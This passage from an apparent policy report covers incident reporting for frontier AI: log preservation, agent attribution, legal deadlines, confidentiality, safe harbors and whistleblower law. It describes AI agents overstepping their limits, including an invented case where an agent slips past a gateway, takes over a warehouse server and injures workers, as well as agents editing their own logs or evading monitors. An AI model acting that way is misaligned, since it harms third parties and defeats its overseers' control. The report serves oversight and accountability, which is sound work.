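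A complaint from outside the company is only useful if it reaches the right people. The guide recommends that companies create a channel for these complaints. Someone has to check it regularly, including at weekends.

### Preserving the logs

Engineers should copy the evidence before interpreting it. For an agent, that means its instructions, its written reasoning, every command it ran, its network traffic, the accounts and passwords it used, the exact version of the model, and whatever the monitors recorded.

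Good security practices can destroy this evidence. The guide recommends running agents on single-use machines where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. If the company wipes the machine after each run, it also deletes the logs unless it has already stored them elsewhere. Shutting an agent down quickly can also erase anything held only in the machine's memory. Engineers should still stop an agent that is endangering people, but they need a way to save a copy of the machine's state as they do so.

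An agent with enough access could edit its own logs, so companies need to store them where agents have no write access. Missing or altered records usually show up as a gap in the timestamps or a mismatch with the victim's own logs. CISA's test for a logging strategy is whether you can use the logs when an attack happens (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). A company can test this in a drill by asking an engineer who wasn't involved to use the logs to reconstruct what one agent did in an afternoon.

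GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Otherwise, a company can delete the records that would explain a failure before anyone knows to ask for them. A sensible rule would probably set two retention periods, because complete network logs are expensive to keep. The company could keep everything for several months, which would have covered the five months between the first visa applications and Anthropic's notice to the State Department. Once an incident comes to light, it would keep the relevant records for years.

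### Working out whose agent it was

The victim of a misbehaving agent often can't tell who was running it. The victim's logs may contain only the address of a rented cloud server, or of a machine the agent passed through at another hacked company. If the agent used a stolen password, its activity may look like an employee's. Even if the victim recognizes a particular model's style, thousands of customers may be using that model, and the developer may have nothing to do with the attack.

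Hugging Face was in this position for days after the July attack, and at first even OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible.

GovAI recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. The simplest method is a label that identifies the agent and gives a contact address whenever it connects to an outside system. This would have helped with the visa forms and the police tip, where the models were using ordinary websites. It would help much less with a break-in, because an agent that has escaped its controls may no longer send the label.

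A register kept by the developer is harder to evade. The company would use a gateway that its agents can't alter to record which addresses and accounts each agent used. If a victim sent in an address and a time, an engineer could look them up in minutes. But the register would miss any traffic that got around the gateway, and the victim would still have to know which developer to ask. A shared contact point that forwards such questions to every large developer would solve the second problem.

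The company also needs to know which accounts its agents have. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends listing them in advance, including service accounts and API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to one another). Saul also recommends mapping where data flows, documenting how the system fails, and deciding which parts staff can isolate without bringing down the rest.

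That last decision matters because a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that ordinary incident response creates this risk because it doesn't deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe.

Responsibility is also unsettled when a customer runs the agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas that still need work. Until someone settles this, the developer and customer can at least specify in their contract who investigates an incident and who files the report.

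### Deciding whether to report

One named person should decide whether an event is reportable, with a deputy for nights and holidays. An engineer who knows what the agent did and a lawyer who knows what the definitions mean should advise them. The head of the product that failed shouldn't make the decision.

The usual mistake is to wait for certainty. Engineers want to confirm the cause before they involve the lawyers, and the lawyers want the facts before they give an opinion. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour reporting period, so the time may run out while each group waits for the other. An investigator could later find evidence of that belief in the company's chat messages, such as an engineer writing "this looks like ours" three days before the official date of discovery.

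A decision log records, for each event, when an employee first had the relevant facts, what the company knew, which laws it considered, and what it decided and why. It should include decisions not to report, since a regulator is most likely to question those. An engineer who disagrees with a decision should be able to say so in the log as well as through the company's internal channel for safety concerns.

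The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies respond better if they have tested their escalation procedures and already know the outside specialists they would call. A drill could start with a vague complaint at ten on a Saturday night and measure how long the complaint takes to reach someone with the authority to file a report.

### Reporting in phases

Phased reporting separates what an authority needs immediately from what takes weeks to establish. The first notice covers what happened, whether people are still in danger and whom to call. Updates correct it and add to it. The final report explains the cause and the fix.

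Of the four laws, only the EU's requires all three phases, as set out in the Code of Practice. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must report the chain of events, the root cause, any connected patterns it found while monitoring the model in use, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends.

The developer has to keep its documentation for at least five years. By then it will have replaced the model several times, and the records may be the only way to tell whether a new failure repeats an old one.

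The 60 days start when the incident is resolved rather than when it is discovered, so a company could delay its final report by not declaring the incident resolved. Having to keep sending updates makes this less tempting, but the AI Office should watch for repeated updates with nothing new in them. A company can avoid suspicion of stalling by stating in its first report when it will consider the incident resolved, for example on the day the victim confirms that its systems are clean and the new controls have passed their tests.

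If the first notice lists one victim and the third update lists four, readers need to know whether the incident grew or the company miscounted. Each version should keep the earlier statement, mark it as wrong and explain the change. A company that files in several places also has to correct every copy, including those sent to states that don't require updates, so that authorities comparing reports don't find conflicting accounts.

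### Finding the root cause

Investigators can easily stop too early. In the visa case, Hoefer explains, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

The practice page failed to load, but if the investigators had stopped at that cause, Anthropic would have fixed only the page. They also had to ask why a model in a test could reach a live government site, why it treated the real form as an acceptable substitute, and why nobody noticed in May. A repeat incident is the clearest sign that the analysis was shallow or, as in this case, that nobody detected the first event.

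The second question is the hardest because a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, and the same model can behave differently on the same task. One approach is to repeat the task many times in a sealed environment, changing one condition at a time. Suppose the model looks for a live site in 6 of 50 runs when the practice page is broken, and in none of 50 when the page works. Then the broken page probably triggers the behavior, though this doesn't explain why the model responds that way.

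### Recording the fix

The record of a fix should include what the company changed, who approved the change, when it took effect and how the company tested it. GovAI wants developers to be required to plan fixes for failures, and wants someone to follow up to make sure they carry out those plans.

Companies are most likely to fool themselves about the test result. If the model in this example behaves well in 50 runs out of 50 after further training, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs the upper limit falls to about 1%, but a company that runs the task 10,000 times a month could still see about 100 repeats a month. Blocking the model's access to live sites is a much stronger fix, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic made this kind of fix when it suspended live internet access for its internal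 evaluations.

A temporary fix like that needs an end date or an owner. Otherwise someone eventually restores access for a good reason without knowing why the company removed it.

### A worked timeline

In this invented case, a company in California sells a frontier model in New York and the EU and also uses it internally. The California, New York and EU rules all cover the model. On Tuesday 2 February 2027, an agent doing overnight software work runs short of computing power. It gets past the company's gateway and takes over a server at a cold-storage warehouse near Rotterdam. The server controls the warehouse's ventilation, which fails. Refrigerant gas builds up, and two workers go to hospital.

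The warehouse's logs contain only a cloud provider's address, and the provider takes two days to forward the complaint to its customer. An engineer matches the address to one of the company's agents at 18:00 on Thursday. Every deadline runs from then except the 24-hour one, which starts when the company discovers an imminent danger. All times are in UTC, so 18:00 is 10:00 in California and 19:00 in Brussels.

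| Date and time | Event or deadline | Known | Mark as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 4 Feb, 18:00 | Engineer finds the match; company stops the agent at 18:20 | The address is the company's; two people are in hospital | Whether the agent caused the ventilation failure |
| Thu 4 Feb, 21:00 | Engineers find that the agent left a program that will restart on the server; they phone the warehouse at once | The ventilation could fail again | Whether there are other copies |
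| Fri 5 Feb, 21:00 | 24-hour notice due under both state laws; the company has already told the Dutch police | The warehouse removed the program on Thursday night | Whether other companies are affected |
| Sun 7 Feb, 18:00 | New York's 72-hour notice due; California gets the same text | Logs confirm that the agent took over the server | Why it did so; how badly the workers are hurt |
| Tue 9 Feb, 18:00 | First EU report due, for a serious cybersecurity breach | The agent also entered a second company's server and did no damage there | Root cause; how badly the workers are hurt |
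| Fri 19 Feb, 18:00 | California's 15 days end; last day to report serious harm to health in the EU | One worker has lasting lung damage; the gateway had a faulty setting | Why no monitor raised an alarm |
| Tue 9 Mar | First EU update due | An earlier software change had cut off the monitor | How often the model would do this again |
| Fri 19 Mar | Incident resolved | Both victims' systems are clean; the new gateway has passed its tests | Nothing that affects safety at the two sites |
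| Tue 18 May | Final EU report due | Chain of events, root cause and repairs | Anything the company could not establish, with the reason |

The company's lawyers could argue that the EU deadline should run from Saturday, when the company confirmed the agent's role from the logs. That would gain two days, but the report is short, so the extra time isn't worth an argument with the regulator.

The New York deadline falls on a Sunday evening, and the company shouldn't count on extra time for the weekend. The 24-hour notice is the easiest to miss. The company thought the danger was over once it had stopped the agent at 18:20 on Thursday, and it discovered the second danger only because someone kept looking.

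The two days the complaint spent with the cloud provider don't count toward any of the deadlines, although they were the most dangerous part of the incident.

### A usable first notice

The notice below adds a few fields to the short list in the state laws, to make the notice useful to its reader. The company sends it to New York and California on Sunday afternoon.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | First notice, version 1, sent 7 February 2027, 15:00 UTC |
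| Contact | Names of the incident lead and deputy; a phone number that someone answers day and night |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing injury. Loss of control: confirmed. Link to the injuries: suspected |
| Key times | Agent entered the server on 2 February at 02:10. Company had reason to believe its agent was responsible on 4 February at 18:00 |
| What happened | An agent left its permitted network and took over a server at a warehouse near Rotterdam. The server also controlled the ventilation, which failed |
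| Model and setting | Name and version of the model; internal use, not a test |
| Harm | Two workers in hospital. Severity: unknown |
| Danger now | Agent stopped on 4 February at 18:20. Warehouse removed the remaining program at 22:40. Other affected systems: unknown; search continues |
| Who has been told | The warehouse and the Dutch police. EU AI Office: by 9 February |
| Identifiers | Network addresses and account names that the agent used |
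| Evidence | Agent's instructions, commands and network logs, copied to storage that agents can't reach |
| Still unknown | Why the agent left its network; why no monitor raised an alarm |
| Next update | 9 February, or sooner if the company finds another victim |

The labels "confirmed", "suspected" and "unknown" let the company file on time without overstating what it knows. A blank field is worse than "unknown", because the reader can't tell whether the company looked. A vague sentence such as "an agent behaved unexpectedly and affected a third party" is worse still, because the agency would have to call the company to learn whether anyone was hurt.

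The identifiers let an agency connect reports from different companies. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026, partly for this purpose, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). The new form also has fewer duplicate questions and helps analysts decide which reports to read first. In the warehouse case, the second victim might file its own report about an unknown intruder. If both reports contain the same network address, an analyst can match them before either company knows the other exists.

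## Keeping reported information confidential

In the hypothetical warehouse case, the company's later reports reveal the faulty setting that let the agent past the gateway, the name of a model that only its own staff use, and the fact that no monitor raised an alarm. The company wants to keep all three from the public, but it has a different reason for each, and only some of those reasons justify secrecy.

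### Secrets, weaknesses and embarrassment

Knowing the faulty setting would help an attacker. Other companies may use the same gateway software with the same setting, so publishing it could hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. Officials should therefore keep it secret even if the company doesn't mind. Few people inside government need to know it. The secrecy can end once everyone affected has fixed the setting, although some information, such as a way to get weapons advice from a model, may never be safe to publish.

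A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. The model's name could qualify, though training methods and customer lists are clearer examples. The danger is that a competitor finds out, so officials can safely read trade secrets if they don't pass them on. A time limit on confidentiality also makes sense, because most of these secrets soon lose their value.

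The failure of the monitors is embarrassing, and it is also what a customer would most want to know. A company can fairly ask to see a public statement about its failures before it is published and correct any errors, but it shouldn't be able to suppress the statement. Voluntary reports are an exception, because they depend on a promise of confidentiality.

### What companies may black out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports it publishes. Each redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Protecting the developer's reputation is not a permitted ground. New York and Illinois allow redactions on the same grounds as California.

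In all three states, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the original text for five years. The description would have to say more than "confidential" over a black bar, for example "two paragraphs on how testers got past the biology safeguard, removed for public safety."

The weakness of these rules is that officials don't routinely see the unredacted documents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an earlier version of the New York law gave the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols. The final text has no such clause. Illinois will let independent auditors read the unredacted documents, but the state gets a redacted copy of the audit report. An unjustified redaction might break the law, but an attorney general would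 first have to suspect a problem in text that nobody outside the company had read.

Omitting information is probably a bigger loophole than redacting it improperly. As an analysis for the California State Assembly points out, SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures, so a company can also avoid redactions by writing less. If it leaves out an awkward detail, it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep a record of the detail for five years.

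Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full documents and the public gets a summary at most. The company may remove from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must still describe the safeguards and the risk assessment results in general terms. The Code doesn't require the company to mark what it removed, so European readers can't tell where the gaps are.

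### Records requests and official secrecy

Public-records laws let anyone ask a government office for its files. The three states exempt most AI safety reports from these laws.

| Rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from records requests | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; employees' reports | Incident reports; internal-use summaries, although the wording is faulty | Same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |
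| Officials who may read internal-use summaries | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorized to know | Same as California |
| Risks of passing an incident report to another authority | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Same as California |
| Anonymized yearly report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

The faulty wording in New York is a cross-reference. The New York State Legislature's text exempts internal-use assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, and the state's general protection for trade secrets might apply anyway, but the legislature should fix it before companies start filing in January.

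The limits on which officials may read a report apply only to internal-use summaries. None of the three laws sets a similar limit for incident reports, even though these are more likely to describe a weakness that someone could exploit right away.

California's legislature had to justify the exemption because the state constitution protects public access to records. It said the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. Both concerns weaken once the company has fixed the problem, but the exemption never expires. It also covers the whole report, including parts that would not help an attacker.

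An exemption from public records requests lets an office refuse to release a report but doesn't require its staff to keep it confidential. The three AI laws set no penalty for an official who leaks a report, though other laws may. A state exemption also doesn't cover a copy sent to the federal government, which is subject to federal records law.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 extend these protections to documents from developers of general-purpose models.

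People can still request documents under the EU's general rules on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The state exemptions have no public-interest exception, so they apply no matter how much the public needs the information.

### Handling a sensitive report

Companies should send reports through an encrypted portal rather than by email, which leaves copies on several servers and is easy to forward to the wrong person. They should confirm the portal's address through a contact they already know, because an attacker could set up a fake one to learn about companies' weaknesses. If an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent may still be inside the company's network, staff should write and send the report from a device that isn't connected to that network.

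Limiting how many people can read a report matters as much as encrypting it. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of leaking or losing a report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak or loss in a year is then about 5% with five readers and about 63% with 100. An office can reduce the risk by splitting each report into a short notice that many officials can read and a technical annex that only named specialists can open, with a log of who opened the annex and when.

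When information is too sensitive to hand over, the recipient can read it at the company's premises without taking a copy. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to require that auditors work on site and to restrict note-taking and copying.

On-site reading makes it hard to consult the material later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies shown the White House's rules for testing AI models are essentially relying on memory. A regulator in that position couldn't check a figure a month later or compare two companies' answers. It would help if the regulator could take away written conclusions, once the company had checked them for secrets, and if the company kept the exact version the regulator read for later reference.

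### How far anonymity can protect six companies

Removing names works well in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but much less well for frontier AI. If six companies take part, someone with no other information has a one in six chance of guessing which one had the incident. Staff at the other companies can rule out their own, which leaves five candidates.

Technical details quickly shorten the list, as this invented example shows.

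| Detail added to the summary | Companies that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The agent had been working for more than three days | 4 |
| The company runs its own data centers | 2 |
| The company released the model that month | 1 |

Three yes-or-no details can be enough to identify one company out of six, if each rules out about half of the remaining candidates. A report that engineers can learn from will usually contain more than three.

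Some companies are also more likely than others to be responsible for a given failure. If one company runs half of all agents and its agents fail as often as everyone else's, a guess that it was responsible will be right about half the time. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, which will give anyone trying to identify the company a set of names to start from.

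Published totals can also reveal information about individual companies. Suppose a state reports a total of 40 incidents in a year, and five of the six companies publish their own figures, which add up to 37. Readers can then work out that the sixth company had three.

Anonymous summaries still help when the lesson doesn't depend on the company and the authority can combine several events. From a summary such as "In four of this year's 15 incidents, a software update had disconnected the monitor", every developer can learn to check its own updates without any company being identified. Delaying publication by several months also helps, because readers find it harder to match the summary to a recent release or news story. Anonymous summaries are less useful for a single dramatic incident, because once the authority has removed enough detail to hide the company, engineers can't learn much from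 what is left, and people will probably guess the company anyway.

Government should see the names in reports even when the public doesn't. Without them, the office receiving the reports can't ask follow-up questions, tell whether two reports describe the same event, or notice that one company has had the same failure repeatedly. It would also struggle to warn victims. The office should therefore wait to remove names until it shares the information with others.

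### The case against secrecy

A hospital choosing between two AI agents would want to know if one of them had escaped its controls three times last year. Under the state laws, it may be unable to find out, because the incident reports are exempt from disclosure and the yearly summaries leave out names. The people most exposed to a failure could then be unable to protect themselves from a danger that both the company and the government know about.

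Secrecy also protects the office that receives the reports from scrutiny. If it gets 12 reports and acts on none of them, journalists can't discover this from the files. Legislators have to decide whether the reporting thresholds are right, but they see only the totals unless officials choose to send them the reports.

Researchers also lose information. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models. The center tests models before release, so outsiders can't easily replace its findings.

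Releasing information years later doesn't solve the problem. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the federal testing rules, describes the value of the records as "measured in weeks" in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). New models were already going through the review, and Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections for a related program.

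The usual argument against publishing reports is that it would make companies less candid. This is convincing for voluntary reports and detailed accounts of what went wrong, but less so for the short notices that the state laws require, because little in them would help an attacker once the problem is fixed. Publication would still give companies another reason to decide that a borderline event isn't reportable, so it would work best with clear rules about which events must be reported.

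### The unpublished federal testing rules

The dispute over access led to a lawsuit over the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews powerful models before release. The White House finished the framework around 1 August 2026 and days later told a handful of companies that it wouldn't publish the text. Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, and sued on 1 September.

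The government refused in a letter dated 30 October, which became public in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of documents that came with the letter. The government withheld all 60 pages:

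- The framework itself takes up seven pages. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages long, discusses the legal authority of the agencies involved. The government again cited internal deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" that may use a model before release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

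The government's case for confidentiality is strongest for the customer lists, which are ordinary commercial secrets, although the public has an interest in knowing who gets early access to a powerful model. It is weakest for the framework, which can't be a company's trade secret because the government wrote it for companies to follow.

The national security claim is also puzzling, because that exemption covers only properly classified information, and an official said in August that the framework wasn't classified, according to The Next Web. The government may have classified it since then, or the document may mention the benchmarks for hacking ability or the threshold for covered models, both of which are classified. Publishing those could show foreign governments what the US can detect, or help a company keep a model just below the threshold.

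That would be a good reason to black out some lines, but the government withheld all seven pages. Federal law requires an agency to release any material that no exemption covers, unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. The government says it can't separate anything. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim in the documents it reviewed.

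The secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists uncertainties including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company can share its model with foreign governments. A developer needs to know both before it can plan a release.

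### Where to draw the line

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions of the federal framework, but argues that it must disclose the standards, requirements and structure. The table applies this sensible compromise to companies' reports. Its time limits are suggestions, and no current law sets them.

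| Information | Who should see it | When it should become public |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and review procedures | Everyone | Immediately, except for details that would help someone evade a test |
| The company, date, type and harm of an incident that the law requires it to report | The authority and the victims at once | After 90 days, or earlier if the company has fixed the problem |
| How long a failure went unnoticed, and which safeguards failed | The authority | With the facts above, without instructions for repeating the failure |
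| Attack methods and unrepaired weaknesses | Named specialists, and anyone who has to make the repair | After the repair; never, if the information would help someone build a weapon |
| Training methods, customer lists and product plans | Officials who need them | When they lose their commercial value, with a review every two years |
| Voluntary near-miss reports | The body that receives them | Only in combined, anonymous form |

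The second row would name companies, which the states' yearly reports won't do. Companies have to file their reports anyway, and there are so few developers that anonymity would protect a company only briefly.

Companies and the public will still disagree about particular redactions. A company shouldn't make the final decision, because it benefits from a broad reading of "trade secret". The agency that receives the reports understands them better than most outsiders, but it may want to hide its own inaction. Courts are independent but slow. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks just to get the government's refusal.

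An independent reviewer could settle most disputes faster. For each redaction, the company would list the length, the legal ground and the date when it will reconsider the redaction. Anyone could challenge an entry. The reviewer would then read the original at the company and decide within 30 days, with an appeal to a court available. The reviewer would need a security clearance and some technical knowledge. Such a list can be useful by itself. In the federal case, it gave the public the framework's title, date and length without revealing any of its rules.

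New York is better placed than California to try this because its office can write rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's agency has no such broad power. The New York office could probably require the list by regulation, though giving a reviewer the power to order publication might require a new law.

The rules should also set out what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Text withheld for public safety should stay secret, because nobody can take back instructions for an attack once they are released. Text withheld as a trade secret should be released unless the company gets a court order, so that the company has a reason to help the reviewer finish on time.

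## Protecting companies and employees who report

The states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but someone suing the company can still ask a judge to order the company to hand over its copy. In the warehouse case, the injured workers' lawyers could use the notice to New York as evidence.

### What a report costs the company

Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents deleted data from another business's server. It thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. All the figures here are invented.

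| Cost | If the company reports | If it hides the incident and someone finds out |
|---|---|---|
| State fine for the failure itself | $1 million | $1 million |
| State fine for not reporting | None | $1 million |
| Lawsuits, with $50 million at stake | $20 million (40% chance of losing) | $30 million (60% chance of losing) |
| Lost business | $3 million | $18 million |
| Total | $24 million | $50 million |

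Getting caught costs about twice as much as reporting, but the company expects to get caught only one time in five. The expected cost of hiding the incident is therefore $10 million, which is $14 million less than the cost of reporting it. The next table shows how different rules would change this difference.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
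| No protection | $24 million | $10 million | Hide |
| The state waives its fine for companies that report | $23 million | $10 million | Hide |
| Plaintiffs can't use the report, which cuts their chance of winning to 10% | $9 million | $10 million | Report |
| The fine for hiding an incident rises to $100 million | $24 million | $29.8 million | Report |
| The chance of discovery rises to 50% | $24 million | $25 million | Report |

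Waiving the fine gives a company almost no protection, because state fines are small compared with what lawsuits can cost. The leniency that White House officials reportedly discussed in November has the same weakness, since it concerned regulators and not private plaintiffs. Preventing plaintiffs from using the report as evidence helps much more, but only if they need it to win. If the agent left clear traces on the victim's server, they may win without the report.

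The same costs can discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose a test of whether agents escape their controls costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a bad result. The company expects early repairs to save it $6 million on average, so the test is worth running. If the law makes the company disclose bad results, and each disclosure costs $24 million, the expected cost of the test rises to $9.2 million and the company is better off skipping it. If each disclosure costs only $9 million, the expected cost is $4.7 million and the test is worth running. A legal minimum for testing, which Arnold and Llerena favor, would require the company to test, but it could still run a weak test.

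### Building a safe harbor

A safe harbor shields a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it reports in good faith. Kolt and colleagues propose one for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, modeled on environmental and financial regulations. They don't work out the details, but those regulations show what lawmakers would have to decide.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, in its present form since 2000, lets a company avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, generally within 60 days. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and companies that recently committed the same violation.

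US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and bars customers from suing them for doing so. Banks can still face penalties for their own failures to prevent money laundering.

An AI developer that reports its own agent is in the position of the polluter, so the environmental policy is the closer model. The banking rule suits reports about users. If a developer tells the police that a customer seems to be planning an attack, it shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit from that customer.

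The last column below is a suggestion for AI incidents and isn't part of any current law.

| Design choice | Environmental audit policy | Possible rule for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | The punitive part of the fine | State fines for the reported failure; use of the report as evidence in lawsuits |
| What stays | Recovery of the money saved | Compensation for victims; use of logs and witnesses as evidence |
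| Which reports | Violations that the company found voluntarily | Near misses, and incidents without death or serious injury |
| Deadline | 21 days after discovery | First notice within 72 hours, full account within 30 days |
| Repair | Generally 60 days | Stop the danger at once, warn victims, repair the cause within 60 days |
| Exceptions | Serious harm; repeat violations, usually within three years | Recklessness; destroyed or hidden evidence; a repeat within two years of discovering the first failure |

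Recklessness means that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, for example if managers kept the agents running after engineers had twice warned that a gateway didn't work. The rule should define recklessness narrowly, because if any earlier warning counted, engineers would come under pressure not to write warnings down.

The 2026 cases show why the exceptions need careful wording. Under the environmental policy, a company generally has to come forward before the government or a plaintiff would have found the violation anyway. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI understood its own role, so a similar rule might have denied OpenAI any protection. Yet OpenAI revealed whose agents were involved in the attack, which no one else knew. A better rule would protect a company that gives the authorities important facts they don't have.

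In the visa case, Anthropic hadn't noticed the first batch of forms when its models submitted the second, so the repeat exception shouldn't apply. It should apply if a company finds a failure, doesn't fix the cause and then has the same failure again.

State attorneys general could publish a policy of leniency for prompt reports without a new law, because in all three states only they can sue for the main civil penalties, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. They couldn't stop private lawsuits. Illinois's AI law rules out lawsuits based only on a violation of it but leaves people's other legal rights intact. Someone injured by an AI agent in Illinois can't sue the company for filing its report late, but can still sue over the injury. Keeping reports out of such cases would take legislation.

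GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. If companies reported incidents that the authorities hadn't known about, and did so sooner than before, that would be better evidence of success than a rise in the number of reports. A rise alone wouldn't be enough, since companies might file trivial reports to get the protection.

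### The risk of excusing harm

Critics fear that a safe harbor lets companies escape liability for their mistakes by filing paperwork. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that proposes federal legislation requiring a federal agency to test models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for such a system. When the other controls are this weak, the threat of a lawsuit may be the main thing keeping a company careful.

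That is a good argument against blanket immunity, but not against a narrow rule that covers only the report. Victims could still demand the logs, question the engineers and collect damages. They may even be better off, because the company has to warn them to qualify for protection, and they might otherwise never learn whose agent harmed them.

Victims would still lose something, because the report may be the clearest account of what happened, and without it an expert would have to reconstruct events from the logs. This loss seems acceptable in exchange for learning about near misses, which have no victims to compensate, but it is too great when someone has died. Companies must report most fatal incidents anyway, and a large fine for hiding them, as in the fourth row of the second table, gets them reported without taking anything from the victims' families.

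### Which employees have protection

The option in the last row of that table works without immunity for the company. Protecting employees is one way to raise the chance of discovery, because they often know about a failure long before any regulator does.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
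| California's SB 53 | "Covered" employees, who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law | Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| Illinois | Any employee | A violation of any law; a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members |
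| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | A violation of any law; a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors, public bodies |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and others who work with the company | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company's own channel, authorities, in some cases the public |

Illinois copied California's category of covered employees and also lets them report to the state's emergency agency. But the category matters much less in Illinois, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who in good faith reports a danger to a government agency, even if the danger threatens 50 or fewer people. Illinois also added a ban on retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the AI law. The ban doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures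 to the press or the public.

New York relies on its existing labor law to protect employees who report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the New York law covers contractors and applies even if the danger is to a single person. Employees generally must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

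Anyone can contact the EU's AI Office through its online whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports. The EU Code of Practice commits companies not to retaliate and to tell their workers about the whistleblower policy every year. The EU's whistleblower directive adds protection that workers can enforce in court, but according to METR, it covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco who used the tool might therefore have no protection in Europe. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports, so this engineer would be safer also reporting to California's Attorney General.

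### Did California protect too few people?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments to SB 53 in early September 2025, weeks before it became law, greatly weakened its whistleblower protections. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. According to the newspaper, the final law covers only staff in critical safety roles and protects them only if someone has already suffered harm or if they predict a catastrophe.

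The criticism about contractors is right. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote days after the amendments, lists the removal of contractors. This is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests. LawAI thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are employees, but few people would risk their careers on that argument.

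Other staff do have some protection, contrary to the newspaper's claim. The Counsel Stack's copy of the law, *California § 1107.1* (2025), expressly preserves the rights of employees "who are not covered employees" to report violations. So a salesperson who learns that the company hid a critical safety incident can tell the state.

Covered employees can also report a danger before it causes harm. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, not proof that a disaster will happen. The definition of a critical safety incident, which includes deaths and injuries, helps determine which employees are covered, but it doesn't limit them to reporting harm that has already occurred.

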